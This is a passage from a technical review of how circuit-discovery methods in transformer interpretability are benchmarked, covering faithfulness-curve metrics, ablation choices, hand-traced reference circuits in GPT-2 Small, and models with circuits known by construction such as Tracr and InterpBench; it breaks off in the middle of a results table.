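| Circuit size | Edges in GPT-2 Small | Weight, linear axis | Weight, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32 | 0.0005 | 0.050 |
| 0.2% | 65 | 0.002 | 0.116 |
| 0.5% | 162 | 0.004 | 0.116 |
| 1% | 325 | 0.0075 | 0.100 |
| 2% | 650 | 0.02 | 0.116 |
| 5% | 1,625 | 0.04 | 0.116 |
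| 10% | 3,249 | 0.075 | 0.100 |
| 20% | 6,498 | 0.2 | 0.116 |
| 50% | 16,245 | 0.4 | 0.116 |
| 100% | 32,491 | 0.25 | 0.050 |

The linear weights add up to 0.999 because they leave out sizes below 0.1%. The five sizes up to 2% account for 3.4% of the total weight, and the three largest account for 85%. For IOI on GPT-2 Small, where the reference circuit has 1,041 edges, those five sizes include every tested circuit smaller than the reference. The area under the ROC curve also gives little weight to small circuits.

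The full model always has f = 1, so every method receives 0.25 of CPR regardless of which circuits it finds. The 20% and 50% circuits account for four-fifths of the weight that a method can influence. Both are too large for a person to study, since half of GPT-2 Small is more than 16,000 edges.

Published scores for random rankings confirm that the benchmark's axis is linear. A random subgraph usually breaks the model, so its curve should stay near 0 until the full model brings it to 1. With linear weights, such a curve has a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. On a logarithmic axis, its CPR would be about 0.05. Edin and colleagues list a random CPR of 0.25 for four of the eleven combinations of model and task, including IOI on GPT-2 Small, and no more than 0.32 on the others. In the tables of Arad and colleagues, random CMD ranges from 0.68 to 0.75.

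The small weights at the left of the curve make good methods hard to tell apart. If one method has f = 0 below 1% of the edges and f = 1 from there on, its CMD is 0.0005 + 0.002 + 0.004, or about 0.007. A second method that needs 5% of the edges to reach f = 1 scores 0.034. On GPT-2 Small, the first method leaves 325 edges to explain and the second leaves 1,625, but in a table with two decimals their scores are 0.01 and 0.03. Both look almost perfect because random ranking scores 0.75.

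A minor flaw in a large circuit can outweigh that difference. If the first method's 50% circuit had an f of 0.9 instead of 1, its CMD would rise by 0.04 and the method would fall behind the second. This result might be right for someone who wants to know whether the whole ranking is sound, but it is a poor guide for someone who wants a small circuit.

### A logarithmic axis, or a target

A logarithmic axis gives every doubling of the circuit the same width. The sizes up to 2% then hold half of the weight, and the two methods just described score 0.28 and 0.50, which are clearly different. But a logarithmic axis can't begin at zero, so someone has to choose the smallest circuit. Starting at 0.01% of the edges instead of 0.1% would lengthen the axis by a third and fill the new part with circuits of three to 32 edges, which rarely do anything useful. The *Area under curve* function in auto_circuit,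 a library for circuit discovery, lets the user choose a logarithmic scale for each axis separately.

Another option is to replace the area with the number of edges a circuit needs before f first reaches a target such as 0.9. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) distinguishes these two quantities and shows that they can favour different models. Elimadi trained two copies of GPT-2 Small on the same billion tokens, one normally and one adversarially. In adversarial training, the model learns to withstand changes to its word embeddings that are chosen to worsen its predictions. This made the model's internal representations simpler by several measures, and Elimadi tested whether its circuits were smaller too. Both models still solved more than 99% of IOI prompts.

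Elimadi ranked the edges of each model with EAP-IG and measured f at 16 circuit sizes, from a single edge to the full graph. The table shows the results and the areas on a linear axis, calculated from the published values of f.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Area, logarithmic axis (maximum about 10.4) | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Area, linear axis (maximum 1) | 0.94 | 0.96 |
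| Edges to reach f = 0.70 | 512 | 1,000 |
| Edges to reach f = 0.80 or 0.85 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Edges to reach f = 0.90 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Edges to reach f = 0.95 | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The ordinary model's circuits score better on the logarithmic area, but the adversarially trained model's circuits score better on the linear area and need fewer edges to reach an f of 0.9. The ordinary model is ahead from 64 edges until the curves cross, between 512 and 1,000 edges. The two areas rank the models differently because half of Elimadi's logarithmic axis lies below 180 edges, whereas 97% of a linear axis lies above 1,000.

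Elimadi uses the area to describe how much behaviour partial subgraphs recover, and uses "circuit size" only for the number of edges at which f reaches a target of at least 0.85. Elimadi argues that below that level, neither subgraph reproduces the behaviour well enough to count as a circuit. The advantage of adversarial training at 0.90 and 0.95 also appeared in three other adversarially trained models that passed the study's checks, and in a pair of models trained on different text.

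The logarithmic area also depends on how negative values of f from small circuits are handled. In both models, f is close to −1 for the smallest circuits, meaning that they do far worse than the empty circuit. Elimadi suspects that ranking by absolute score includes edges that hurt the task. *CircuitKIT* reports negative values unchanged, on the grounds that the sign carries information, but other software could set them to zero. Here, that would give areas of about 4.3 and 4.2, and the ordinary model's clear lead would almost disappear.

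Counting edges up to a target shows how much there is to study, but the count can depend heavily on the exact target. The ordinary model reached 0.89 with 2,000 edges and 0.90 with 4,000, so lowering the target from 0.90 to 0.89 would have halved its circuit. The gap between the models at 0.95 is less sensitive, because the ordinary model was still at 0.91 with 8,000 edges. The count also doesn't show whether faithfulness falls after first reaching the target. The adversarially trained model passed 0.95 at 2,000 edges, then dropped to 0.92 at 4,000. Finally, a circuit with an f of 1.5 passes a target of 0.9 even though it doesn't resemble the model. Reporting several targets, as Elimadi does, addresses the first weakness, but addressing the other two requires plotting the whole curve.

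### Circuits that outperform the model

An f above 1 is common. When the post *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* tested the published IOI circuit by ablating edges instead of nodes, the circuit recovered close to 150% of the model's logit difference. On the benchmark, Nikankin and colleagues report a CPR of 5.62 for EAP-IG on IOI with the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2. The full model contributes 0.25 to that score, so the smaller circuits must have a weighted average f of about 7.

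Faithfulness f can exceed 1 because some components are negative, such as the heads in GPT-2 Small that lower the logit of the correct name. Suppose the empty circuit has a logit difference of 0, helpful edges add 6 in total, and harmful edges subtract 2. The full model then has a logit difference of 4. A circuit with all the helpful edges and none of the harmful ones has a logit difference of 6, so its f is 6/4 = 1.5.

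Suppose the helpful edges make up 1% of the graph, the harmful edges make up another 1%, and f is 0 until a circuit has all the edges it needs. Ranking by signed score puts the helpful edges first and the harmful ones last. f is then 1.5 at every size from 1% to 50%, and the two areas are 1.36 (CPR) and 0.38 (CMD). Ranking by absolute score puts both kinds in the top 2%. f is then 1 at every size from 2% up, so CPR falls to 0.985 and CMD to 0.014.

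The same correct edge scores therefore produce an excellent CPR under one ranking and an excellent CMD under the other, which is why the benchmark uses both. A circuit that behaves exactly like the model at every size can't score above 1 on CPR. UGS, the mask-learning method that rewards agreement with the full model, scores 0.97 on GPT-2 Small's IOI task, behind plain EAP at 1.20. If CPR were read as a measure of how well a method explains the model, this order would probably be backwards.

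CPR also has no known ceiling, so a CPR of 2 could be close to the best possible or far from it. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds of faithfulness are unclear, so they added a model with a known circuit, on which they can compute AUROC. The missing ceiling also distorts averages over tasks, because the tasks with the largest overshoot dominate the mean.

### The dispute over negative components

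CMD penalises overshoot, but Edin and colleagues object that it also penalises methods for correctly identifying strongly harmful components. Such methods give these components high absolute scores, so the components enter the circuit early, lower f and raise CMD. Edin and colleagues report their CMD results in an appendix.

The objection has little force in the example above, where a method that missed the harmful edges would overshoot and score about 0.38, far worse than the 0.014 of a method that found them. But the less accurate method can get a much better score if some of the helpful effect is spread thinly over many edges. Suppose strong helpful edges add 4, weak ones add another 2, and the harmful edges are strong and subtract 2 as before. An accurate method puts the strong edges of both kinds in the first 1% and adds the weak ones only between 20% and 50%. Its f is (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5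 from 1% to 20% and 1 from 50% onwards, for a CMD of 0.18. A method that mistakes the harmful edges for weak ones adds them alongside the weak helpful edges, and the two effects cancel. Its f is 1 from the 1% size onwards, and its CMD is 0.007.

Similarly, Nikankin and colleagues found in practice that ranking edges by absolute score can select too many harmful edges and make a circuit less faithful. They instead reserve a fixed share of each circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and fill the rest by absolute score, tuning the share separately for each model and task. On IOI validation prompts with GPT-2 Small, this cut CMD from 0.041 to 0.022 without changing the edge scores, but it raised CMD on three of the six model-task combinations they tried.

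Arad and colleagues, who include several of the benchmark's creators, recommend CPR for finding circuits that make the model perform well, and CMD for explaining the full algorithm behind a behaviour, including unwanted behaviour. The reply to Edin and colleagues is that, by this standard, the accurate method's 1% circuit in the last example deserves its penalty. Its logit difference is 2 and the model's is 4, so it doesn't replicate the model, however well chosen its edges are.

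This is a good defence of CMD as a measure of how closely circuits match the model, but not as a grade for the edge scores. The benchmark uses CMD to compare discovery methods, and a method can still lose that comparison because it ranked a harmful edge correctly. CPR isn't a substitute, because it rewards a method for identifying harmful edges only by favouring circuits that leave them out. The signs of the edge scores aren't always reliable either. When Nikankin and colleagues recomputed EAP-IG scores on ten resamples of the IOI data, 9.1% of GPT-2 Small's edges with non-negligible scores had positive scores in some samples and negative scores in others.

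Part of the trouble comes from using the logit difference. With KL divergence as the task measure, m(model) is 0, and the formula reduces to

f = 1 − KL(circuit) / KL(empty)

Because KL divergence is never negative, this f can't exceed 1. Leaving out the harmful heads would then lower f instead of raising it, and CPR and CMD would agree on any given family of circuits. An early harmful edge could still lower f, so the objection would still apply, but less strongly.

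### Raising the area without a better circuit

Selecting edges differently can improve a score without revealing anything new about the model. So can training an edge mask on the evaluation measure, for instance to match the model's average logit difference. Because that average is a single number, a great many subgraphs of a 32,491-edge graph can produce it, including some that depend on the substitute signals in ways the intact model never does. Training the mask to maximise the logit difference instead would push f, and therefore CPR, as high as the graph allows.

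Fresh test prompts are only a partial safeguard. The benchmark's private IOI test uses names and objects that don't appear in its public training data, which exposes a mask that has memorised the training prompts. But a mask that exploits the ablation itself may still score well, because the new prompts use the same kind of ablation. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) finds that faithfulness can rank the worse of two equal-sized circuits above the better one, even among circuits that discovery methods produce.

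An easier partner prompt can also raise f. The partner can share more of the original's content, which leaves less for the circuit to compute, or it can have the opposite answer, which lowers the empty circuit's score. The benchmark prevents this by fixing the partners, but researchers who build their own datasets can still choose easier ones.

Averaging over prompts can hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose the logit difference on each of two prompts is 4 for the model and −4 for the empty circuit. A circuit with logit differences of 8 and 0 averages 4, so its f is exactly 1 and it adds nothing to CMD, even though its logit difference is twice the model's on the first prompt and it favors neither answer on the second.

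Something like this happens with real circuits. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, the IOI circuit's average recovery looked reasonable, but few individual prompts came close to 100%, and some exceeded 10,000%. Values that extreme can arise when the denominator is nearly zero for a prompt, so averaging f over prompts instead of averaging the logit differences first would create a new problem. KL divergence avoids the cancellation because it is never negative, so divergences on different prompts can't offset each other. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) judge circuits by the prompts on which their output diverges most from the model's.

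The last route is to submit unrelated circuits. The benchmark's competition accepted either a score for every edge, which gives a single ranking that has to work at every size, or nine separate circuits, one for each size below 100%. A team submitting separate circuits could run a new search for each size and keep whichever result did best on validation prompts. As Arad and colleagues describe the rules, the smaller circuits didn't have to be part of the larger ones. The resulting curve may be higher than any single ranking could achieve, but it no longer describes one circuit growing, and the 1% and 5% circuits might imply incompatible explanations of the same behaviour.

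Arad and colleagues also describe each size as a maximum. Under that wording, a team with a good 2% circuit could enter it again at 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. If that circuit had f = 1, and f stayed between 0 and 1 at the smaller sizes, the team's CMD would be at most about 0.014. The method's scores for the other 98% of the edges would not affect this result. For a ranking that also reached f = 1 at 2%, a drop to 0.8 at the 50% size would add 0.08 to the CMD.

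## Experiments that use circuits traced by hand as the reference

Edge-by-edge ROC scoring of circuits began with the ACDC study. Conmy and colleagues chose five tasks with known circuits. Earlier researchers had traced three of these circuits by hand: IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 Small, and docstring completion in the four-layer model. The other two came from compiled models.

Conmy and colleagues varied ACDC's threshold, Subnetwork Probing's penalty on circuit size and how many top-ranked components HISP kept. They used only 50 IOI sentences, all built from one template, and 100 greater-than sentences. In the main experiments, they ablated edges by substituting signals from a corrupted prompt, and the methods used KL divergence on the three language tasks. They then repeated the experiments with each task's own measure, which is the logit difference for IOI and docstring, and the probability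 of the correct years minus that of the incorrect ones for greater-than. They also tried zero ablation. The table gives the areas under the edge-level ROC curves for the hand-traced circuits.

| Ablation and measure | Task | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted prompt, KL divergence | Docstring | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| | Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| | IOI | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
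| Corrupted prompt, task's own measure | Docstring | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |
| | Greater-than | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| | IOI | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Zero, KL divergence | Docstring | 0.906 | 0.428 | 0.805 |
| | Greater-than | 0.701 | 0.163 | 0.693 |
| | IOI | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |

A different method scores highest on average in each setting. ACDC does best with corrupted prompts and KL divergence (0.90), Subnetwork Probing with the tasks' own measures (0.82), and HISP with zero ablation (0.76). In the main setting, ACDC scores about 0.046 higher than Subnetwork Probing on every task. Switching ACDC from KL divergence to the task's own measure lowers its score by 0.28 on IOI and 0.39 on greater-than, six to eight times its margin over Subnetwork Probing.

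HISP's results with KL divergence are hard to interpret. Like EAP, HISP relies on a gradient that is zero under KL divergence, so in principle its scores should be uninformative. Yet its areas under the ROC curve are well above 0.5 and almost identical under both ablations, so something other than the intended gradient may have produced the ranking.

Conmy and colleagues conclude that ACDC is the best algorithm overall because it has the largest area on IOI, greater-than and one of the compiled models, tracr-reverse. The tracr-reverse claim doesn't match their table, where ACDC scores 0.200 and HISP scores 0.577. Across all five tasks in the main setting, ACDC averages 0.72, HISP 0.71 and Subnetwork Probing 0.66, so ACDC's overall lead is tiny.

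Atkinson and Prakash give quite different averages in their course notes, 0.596 for ACDC and 0.692 for Subnetwork Probing, and call ACDC's results relatively poor. They also say ACDC does badly on the docstring task, but it scores 0.982 there in the current table, so they were probably summarising an earlier version of the paper. The current table supports only the narrower claim that ACDC recovers the three hand-traced circuits somewhat better than Subnetwork Probing when both use KL divergence and corrupted prompts.

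### Sixty-eight correct edges

The study's most quoted result is a single greater-than circuit. ACDC returned 68 of GPT-2 Small's roughly 32,000 edges, and all 68 were in the hand-traced circuit. They covered all five component types the original researchers had described. The reference has 262 edges, so a random choice of 68 would contain about half a correct edge on average, and luck can't explain the result.

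This circuit has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 68/262, or 0.26, because ACDC missed 194 edges. Precision doesn't count missed edges, so a circuit with only one correct edge would also have a precision of 1.

The 68-edge circuit came from a run that used the difference in probabilities, and ACDC's ROC area on greater-than with that measure is 0.461. The two results are compatible because the small circuit is only one point at the far left of the plot, at a recall of 0.26, and most of the area depends on how soon larger circuits include the reference's other 194 edges. Grading nodes instead of edges raises the area in this setting from 0.461 to 0.766, so ACDC apparently found many of the right components but not all the connections between them in the reference.

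Both numbers depend on how Conmy and colleagues connected whole groups of components in the reference. If a method picks the right components, the edges it picks between them are likely to count as correct. Some of the reference connections probably do nothing, in which case the true recall is higher than 0.26.

Their showcase IOI circuit has a similar profile. All nine of its attention heads are among the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified, so its precision on heads is 1 and its recall is 0.35.

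### Edge attribution patching against ACDC

Syed and colleagues scored their faster method, EAP, on the same three tasks. EAP had the largest ROC area on two of them and the largest average area, while ACDC with KL divergence had the largest area on the third. The conclusion that EAP outperforms earlier methods rests partly on its using much less compute.

EAP succeeds even though its estimates of the effect of patching each edge are inaccurate. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues compared these estimates with the exact effects and found a weak relationship (an R² of 0.27), with EAP typically overstating the effect by a factor of about two. The worst errors involved edges from the embeddings. As the signal on such an edge moves from its original value towards its corrupted one, the logit difference follows a curve, but EAP extrapolates in a straight line from the slope at the start.

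A good ROC area requires only that reference edges tend to score further from zero than other edges. They did on IOI, where only six edges outside the reference scored beyond ±0.25. Because EAP ranks by absolute value, it can also rank the negative heads' edges highly, even though their scores mostly have the opposite sign to those of the heads that copy the correct name. Edges from earlier stages of the circuit, such as the heads that detect the repeated name, had scores centred on zero. EAP's top-ranked IOI edges therefore probably come mostly from the end of the circuit, which the ROC area alone doesn't show.

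Syed and colleagues also ran ACDC on the subgraphs that EAP returned for the docstring task. The combination did better than EAP alone, and they recommend running EAP first and then ACDC. Some of this gain could come from varying both thresholds independently, which gave the combination many more chances to find a good circuit.

### Heads, neurons and recall alone

Later papers still used hand-traced circuits but relied on them less. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) relied mainly on faithfulness and put the ROC comparison in an appendix. Its learned edge mask had a slightly larger area under the ROC curve than ACDC on IOI and a slightly smaller one on greater-than.

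Bian and colleagues report the same split for IBCircuit, which learns how much noise each component can tolerate. They scored nodes rather than edges and found that IBCircuit recovered the IOI circuit better than ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and node-level attribution patching, but did worse than ACDC on greater-than. They suggest that greater-than is harder to learn because many answers are correct. The choice of nodes may also matter, because they scored only attention heads. This leaves out the late-layer MLPs, to which the researchers who traced the greater-than circuit attributed the comparison itself.

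Zheng, He and colleagues (2027) report only recall in *S3martCirc*. Their method jointly learns which nodes matter and whether each one transforms information or passes it on. They used it and six other methods to select 50, 100, 150 or 200 nodes from GPT-2's attention heads and individual MLP neurons, removed the nodes with no connection to the input or output, and measured what share of the IOI circuit remained. S3martCirc and activation patching (ablating one node at a time) recovered similar shares, and most of the other methods recovered much less.

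Recall at a fixed size avoids the problem of easy negatives, but these sizes are generous. The reference has 26 heads, so precision can be at most 0.52 at 50 nodes and 0.13 at 200. GPT-2 has only 144 heads, so a rule that returned all of them regardless of the task would have 100% recall at the 150-node limit. Random heads would be a better control than random nodes, and would recover about 35% of the circuit at 50 nodes and 69% at 100.

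Because of the removal step, methods with the same limit can also produce circuits of different sizes. In the paper's main IOI comparison on GPT-2, the final circuits averaged 76 nodes for S3martCirc and 39 for activation patching. If circuit sizes differed similarly in the recall test, equal recall would mean that activation patching was more precise.

### Reasons to doubt the reference

If the hand-traced circuits have extra and missing edges, as Conmy and colleagues expect, a method's mistake can be hard to tell from a mistake in the reference. The negative heads of the IOI circuit are an example. When ACDC prunes edges to keep the logit difference high, it never finds these heads at any threshold, because removing them raises the logit difference. With KL divergence it finds them, but only at a very low threshold that returns 443 edges. That circuit also contains heads that Wang and colleagues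 did not report, such as head 9.2 (layer 9, head 2). The ROC score counts their edges as false positives, but those edges could equally be real parts of the mechanism that the original study missed.

The size of the IOI reference depends on a convention about which edges to count. Conmy and colleagues count 32,923 edges in GPT-2 Small, 432 more than the usual 32,491. The difference is three for each of the 144 heads, which matches the links inside a head from its query, key and value to its output. Other software leaves out such links because they don't join separate components. Without them, the reference loses three edges for each of its 26 heads and shrinks from 1,041 edges to 963. Either convention is fine, and the reference is about 3% of the graph in both, but they shouldn't be mixed, because a method that can't return the internal links could recall at most 92.5% of the 1,041 edges.

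The treatment of MLPs has larger consequences. Wang and colleagues counted MLPs as part of the path between two heads, so an arrow in their diagram covers both direct influence and influence through an MLP. Conmy and colleagues make MLPs separate nodes, so an arrow that stood for a real effect can become a direct edge that carries almost nothing, because the effect runs through an MLP. Wang and colleagues also specified the token positions at which each head acts, but the 1,041-edge version omits these positions.

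The reference circuits can be tested by running them with everything else ablated. The IOI reference keeps 79% of the model's logit difference (3.24 out of 4.11), and the greater-than reference keeps 86% of the probability difference. The 37-edge docstring reference fails, with an average logit difference of −1.6 compared with 0.48 for the full model, which means it favours a wrong variable name. ACDC found a 98-edge circuit that reaches 0.32 and is also closer to the model in KL divergence. At least 61 of those 98 edges still count as errors, because the reference has only 37 edges.

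A task may also have more than one good circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with 12 random seeds on each of three tasks. The resulting circuits had nearly the same size and faithfulness, but any two typically had an overlap of 0.5 to 0.7 (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit). Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.5 share two-thirds of their edges. If the reference is also that size, their average recall can't exceed 83%, however well each circuit works. Edge scoring counts this variation as error, although Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that some of the edges are redundant.

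### How the choice of ablation changes the result

The hand-traced circuits became references partly because they had passed tests of faithfulness. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders kept the published circuits fixed and changed the test. They describe any such test by six choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
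| Level of detail | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, or learned features |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
| Substitute signal | Zero, mean, random noise, or the signal from another prompt |
| Token positions | All of them, or only those outside the circuit's specification |
| Direction | Put corrupted signals into a run on the original prompt, or original signals into a run on the corrupted one |
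| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They surveyed seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. Some of the options differ even though they sound equivalent. For example, one can test whether a circuit is sufficient by corrupting everything outside it, or by running a corrupted prompt and restoring the original signals inside it. In the second version, a restored head sends its output to every later component, so information about the original prompt also travels along edges outside the circuit.

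Wang and colleagues had tested the IOI circuit by replacing the nodes outside it with their mean outputs, taking token positions into account, and found that it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues varied three of these choices:

- Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score considerably. With token positions taken into account, the median was well above 100%.
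- Using signals from another prompt instead of means lowered the score. The drop was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of respecting the positions in the circuit's specification, lowered the score consistently.

Scores ranged from below 0% to above 100% across the combinations. The median well above 100% for edges at specific positions is the most troubling result, because such edges are the closest match to what Wang and colleagues claimed about the model.

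The score also depended on details that few readers would notice. It rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the mean, and it was higher for sentences that mention the repeated name first. Scores for the middle half of the prompts could span 50 percentage points, so Miller and colleagues recommend checking the worst cases as well as the average.

The docstring circuit's scores were just as sensitive to the ablation method. Its discoverers had replaced whole nodes with signals from another prompt, at all positions, and counted how often the circuit's top answer was correct. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit scored much higher with mean values as replacements than with signals from another prompt. The discoverers would have trusted their circuit more after the mean-value test and less after the other edge test. The circuit scored low when restricted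 to the token positions in its original description, which suggests that important computation also happens at positions the description leaves out.

A third circuit shows why the substitute can matter so much. It helps Pythia-2.8B, a larger language model, recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean ablation of the whole model reduces its accuracy to about 33%, which is chance. Ablation with signals from another prompt reduces it to 0%, because the other prompt always names an athlete from a different sport and the model outputs that sport. The circuit also scores 0% under this ablation. Its discoverers wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have the complete circuit, so this score doesn't refute them.

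Miller and colleagues argue that a set of prompts alone does not determine a correct circuit, because the ablation partly defines the task. Their clearest example is a compiled model with an edge that carries only information about token positions. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's value with one from another prompt preserves its useful content, and the circuit can omit the edge. Zero ablation destroys that content, so the circuit must include the edge. Conmy and colleagues used the zero-ablation circuit as their reference but searched with values from other prompts, so the methods scored lower for leaving out an edge that their search could not detect.

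The same reasoning applies to IOI. Under zero ablation, a circuit has to include the parts of the model that signal that a name should come next. Under mean ablation, the mean activations already carry this information, so the circuit only has to select the right name. It makes sense that these different computations have different circuits. Not every choice is arbitrary, though. Miller and colleagues hold that researchers should test a circuit made of edges by ablating edges, and a circuit that specifies token positions by distinguishing those positions in the ablation.

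It is less clear how much of the error in the ACDC study comes from such a mismatch. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation for their final test, but they found the IOI circuit by patching connections with activations from sentences containing three different names. Conmy and colleagues used the same kind of sentence for their corrupted IOI prompts. The search methods and the reference therefore used fairly similar substitute activations, and the larger mismatches are in MLPs and token positions. Miller and colleagues also show only for compiled models that the correct set of edges changes with the ablation. For IOI and docstring, they show that the score of a fixed circuit changes.

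### Comparing methods with a flawed reference

A flawed reference can still rank methods correctly if its errors are unrelated to the methods. Suppose a tenth of the edges in the IOI reference do nothing, and every method ranks them at random among the other useless edges. A perfect method then has an ROC area of about 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Every other method's area also moves a tenth of the way towards 0.5, so the order of the methods stays the same.

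Edges missing from the reference barely affect the ROC area. If the reference also lacked 100 real edges, the perfect method would lose less than another 0.002, because those edges are a tiny part of the roughly 31,000 negatives. Precision would fall much more, to 0.90, because only 937 of the perfect circuit's 1,037 edges would be in the reference.

Errors that favour one kind of method are more serious. Researchers traced these circuits largely by patching one component or connection at a time, so the circuits probably leave out whatever that procedure misses. A discovery method that works the same way will leave out the same parts, and these omissions will be scored as correct. This may partly explain why activation patching did so well in the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, while several methods that train a mask over all nodes at once did badly. It can't be the whole explanation,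 because S3martCirc also trains a mask.

Large effects within one study are the safest to believe. When Conmy and colleagues switched Subnetwork Probing from corrupted prompts to zero ablation, its area under the ROC curve on the greater-than task fell from 0.806 to 0.163. Both tests used the same reference, and errors in it seem unlikely to explain such a large fall. ACDC's lead of 0.046 over Subnetwork Probing is weaker evidence. It appears on all three tasks, but each comparison relies on a single reference and a small set of prompts.

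Disagreements with the reference can also be useful. In one docstring run, ACDC left out two heads from the original eight-head circuit, 0.2 and 0.4, that turned out to be irrelevant on the test prompts. It also returned head 1.0, which wasn't among the eight. The circuit's discoverers had separately found that adding this head improved performance, but didn't know where it belonged. ACDC's edges showed how it connects to the rest of the circuit.

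## Experiments on models whose circuit is known by construction

When a discovery method disagrees with a hand-traced circuit, either could be wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a circuit first and building a model that implements it.

### Compiled models

Tracr compiles short programs, written in a language called RASP, into the weights of a transformer. Operations that act on each token separately become MLPs, and operations that gather information from other positions become attention heads. For example, the program xproportion computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. Given "a x b x", it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5. An MLP can mark each x, and a head can then average the marks. Since the compiler assigns every step to a particular component, the program determines which edges the model uses.

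Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on xproportion and on a program that reverses a list. Under zero ablation, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero. This was an easy test because most weights and activations in a compiled model are exactly zero. Replacing an unused signal with zero therefore changes nothing, and ACDC deletes any edge whose removal has no effect.

ACDC did poorly on both programs when it used corrupted inputs. Joseph Miller and colleagues pointed out that the reference circuit was based on zero ablation, while the search used corrupted inputs. This mismatch probably explains much of the failure on list reversal, which depends heavily on token positions.

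Bhaskar and colleagues report that Edge Pruning also recovered both circuits exactly. Quite different methods can get a perfect result on these two programs, so the programs are useful for catching broken software but can't show which method is better.

Compiled models also differ from trained ones. They are mostly zeros, use only a small part of their activations for the task, and have no superposition, in which several features share the same dimensions. The Tracr paper tried to make the models more realistic by compressing the residual stream, but any component that was entirely zero stayed that way.

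### Training a transformer to follow a chosen circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained small transformers to perform a task using a chosen circuit. Their collection, InterpBench, has 86 models. Of these, 85 follow the circuits of Tracr programs, which do things like removing consecutive duplicates or checking whether a word's length is odd. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 come from an existing collection called TracrBench. The last model follows a simplified IOI circuit that finds the repeated name, passes that information on, and raises the logits of the other names.

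For each program, training starts with the compiled model, which usually has one or two heads per layer, and an untrained transformer with up to four. Gupta and colleagues assign each component of the compiled circuit to a component in the same layer of the untrained transformer, choosing heads at random. The transformer's remaining components should play no part in the task.

They build on interchange intervention training (IIT), which takes two inputs, a base and a source, and runs both models on the base. In the compiled model, it replaces one component's output with that component's output on the source. It does the same to the assigned component of the new transformer, and penalises any difference between the two models' answers.

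Suppose the base is "a x b x", the source is "x x a a", and the component is the MLP that marks each x. After the swap, the compiled model outputs the source's answer, which is 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.5. The new transformer must learn to output the same answer when the same swap is made at its assigned MLP, so that MLP has to encode which tokens are x.

IIT never swaps the components outside the circuit, so it can miss their effects on the output. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a model that should compute 3*x* + 2 and has three nodes, only one of them in the circuit. The other two nodes could add *x* and subtract *x*. Their effects cancel, so the model passes every IIT test, but swapping just one of these two nodes would change the output.

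Gupta and colleagues close the gap with a strictness loss. They swap a spare component's output for its output on the source and penalise the transformer if its answer is no longer the correct one for the base. If H is the compiled model and L the new transformer, the two losses are

interchange loss = Σ Loss( H(*b*; V ← *s*), L(*b*; V′ ← *s*) )

strictness loss = Σ Loss( *y*(*b*), L(*b*; U ← *s*) )

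Here *b* is the base, *s* is the source and *y*(*b*) is the correct answer for the base. V is a component of the compiled circuit, V′ is the component assigned to V, and U is a spare component. The arrow means that the component takes its value from the source. A third loss trains the model to answer correctly when nothing is swapped. The combined method is called strict interchange intervention training (SIIT). Training of the 16 main models continued until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on validation inputs.

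The strictness loss originally swapped one spare component at a time, which allows backup behaviour, where one spare component takes over when another is disabled. For the 69 models they added later, Gupta and colleagues gave each spare component a 50% chance of being swapped, so that many changed at once. They trained the 16 main models, which they used to compare discovery methods, with the original one-at-a-time swaps.

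### Checking that the model uses the circuit

To test the result, Gupta and colleagues swapped one component at a time and counted how often the model's answer changed. In most of the 16 main models, swapping a circuit component always changed the answer. Swapping a spare component never changed more than 9% of answers, and in most models it changed none. Replacing components with their mean outputs separated the two groups in much the same way. In models trained with IIT alone, however, several spare components had large effects.

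The same test separates components inside the circuit from those outside it much less clearly for the hand-traced IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small. Swapping a component in the circuit changed 2.8% of answers on average, compared with 0.9% for one outside it, and some outside components had a larger effect than some inside. These averages exclude the first MLP, which Wang and colleagues had not studied. Swapping it changed 99.9% of answers.

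InterpBench is also imperfect by this test. In the model that copies its input, at least one component labelled as part of the circuit had no measurable effect when swapped. Any method that correctly leaves out such a component will lose points.

Gupta and colleagues also checked whether their models resemble ordinary trained ones. They ran ACDC at many thresholds on compiled, SIIT and ordinarily trained models for the same tasks, replaced the rejected components with their means, and measured the remaining accuracy. Across thresholds, the SIIT models' accuracy correlated with the ordinary models' at 0.80, compared with 0.57 for the compiled models. These figures are averages over only five tasks. Models trained with IIT alone reached 0.86, so forcing the spare components to be irrelevant may make the models somewhat less realistic.

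### Five methods on sixteen models

Gupta and colleagues then compared ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and two versions of Subnetwork Probing by the area under the edge-level ROC curve. One version learns a mask over nodes and the other learns a mask over edges. The table compares ACDC with each of the other methods.

| Compared with ACDC | p-value | Chance that ACDC has the larger area |
|---|---|---|
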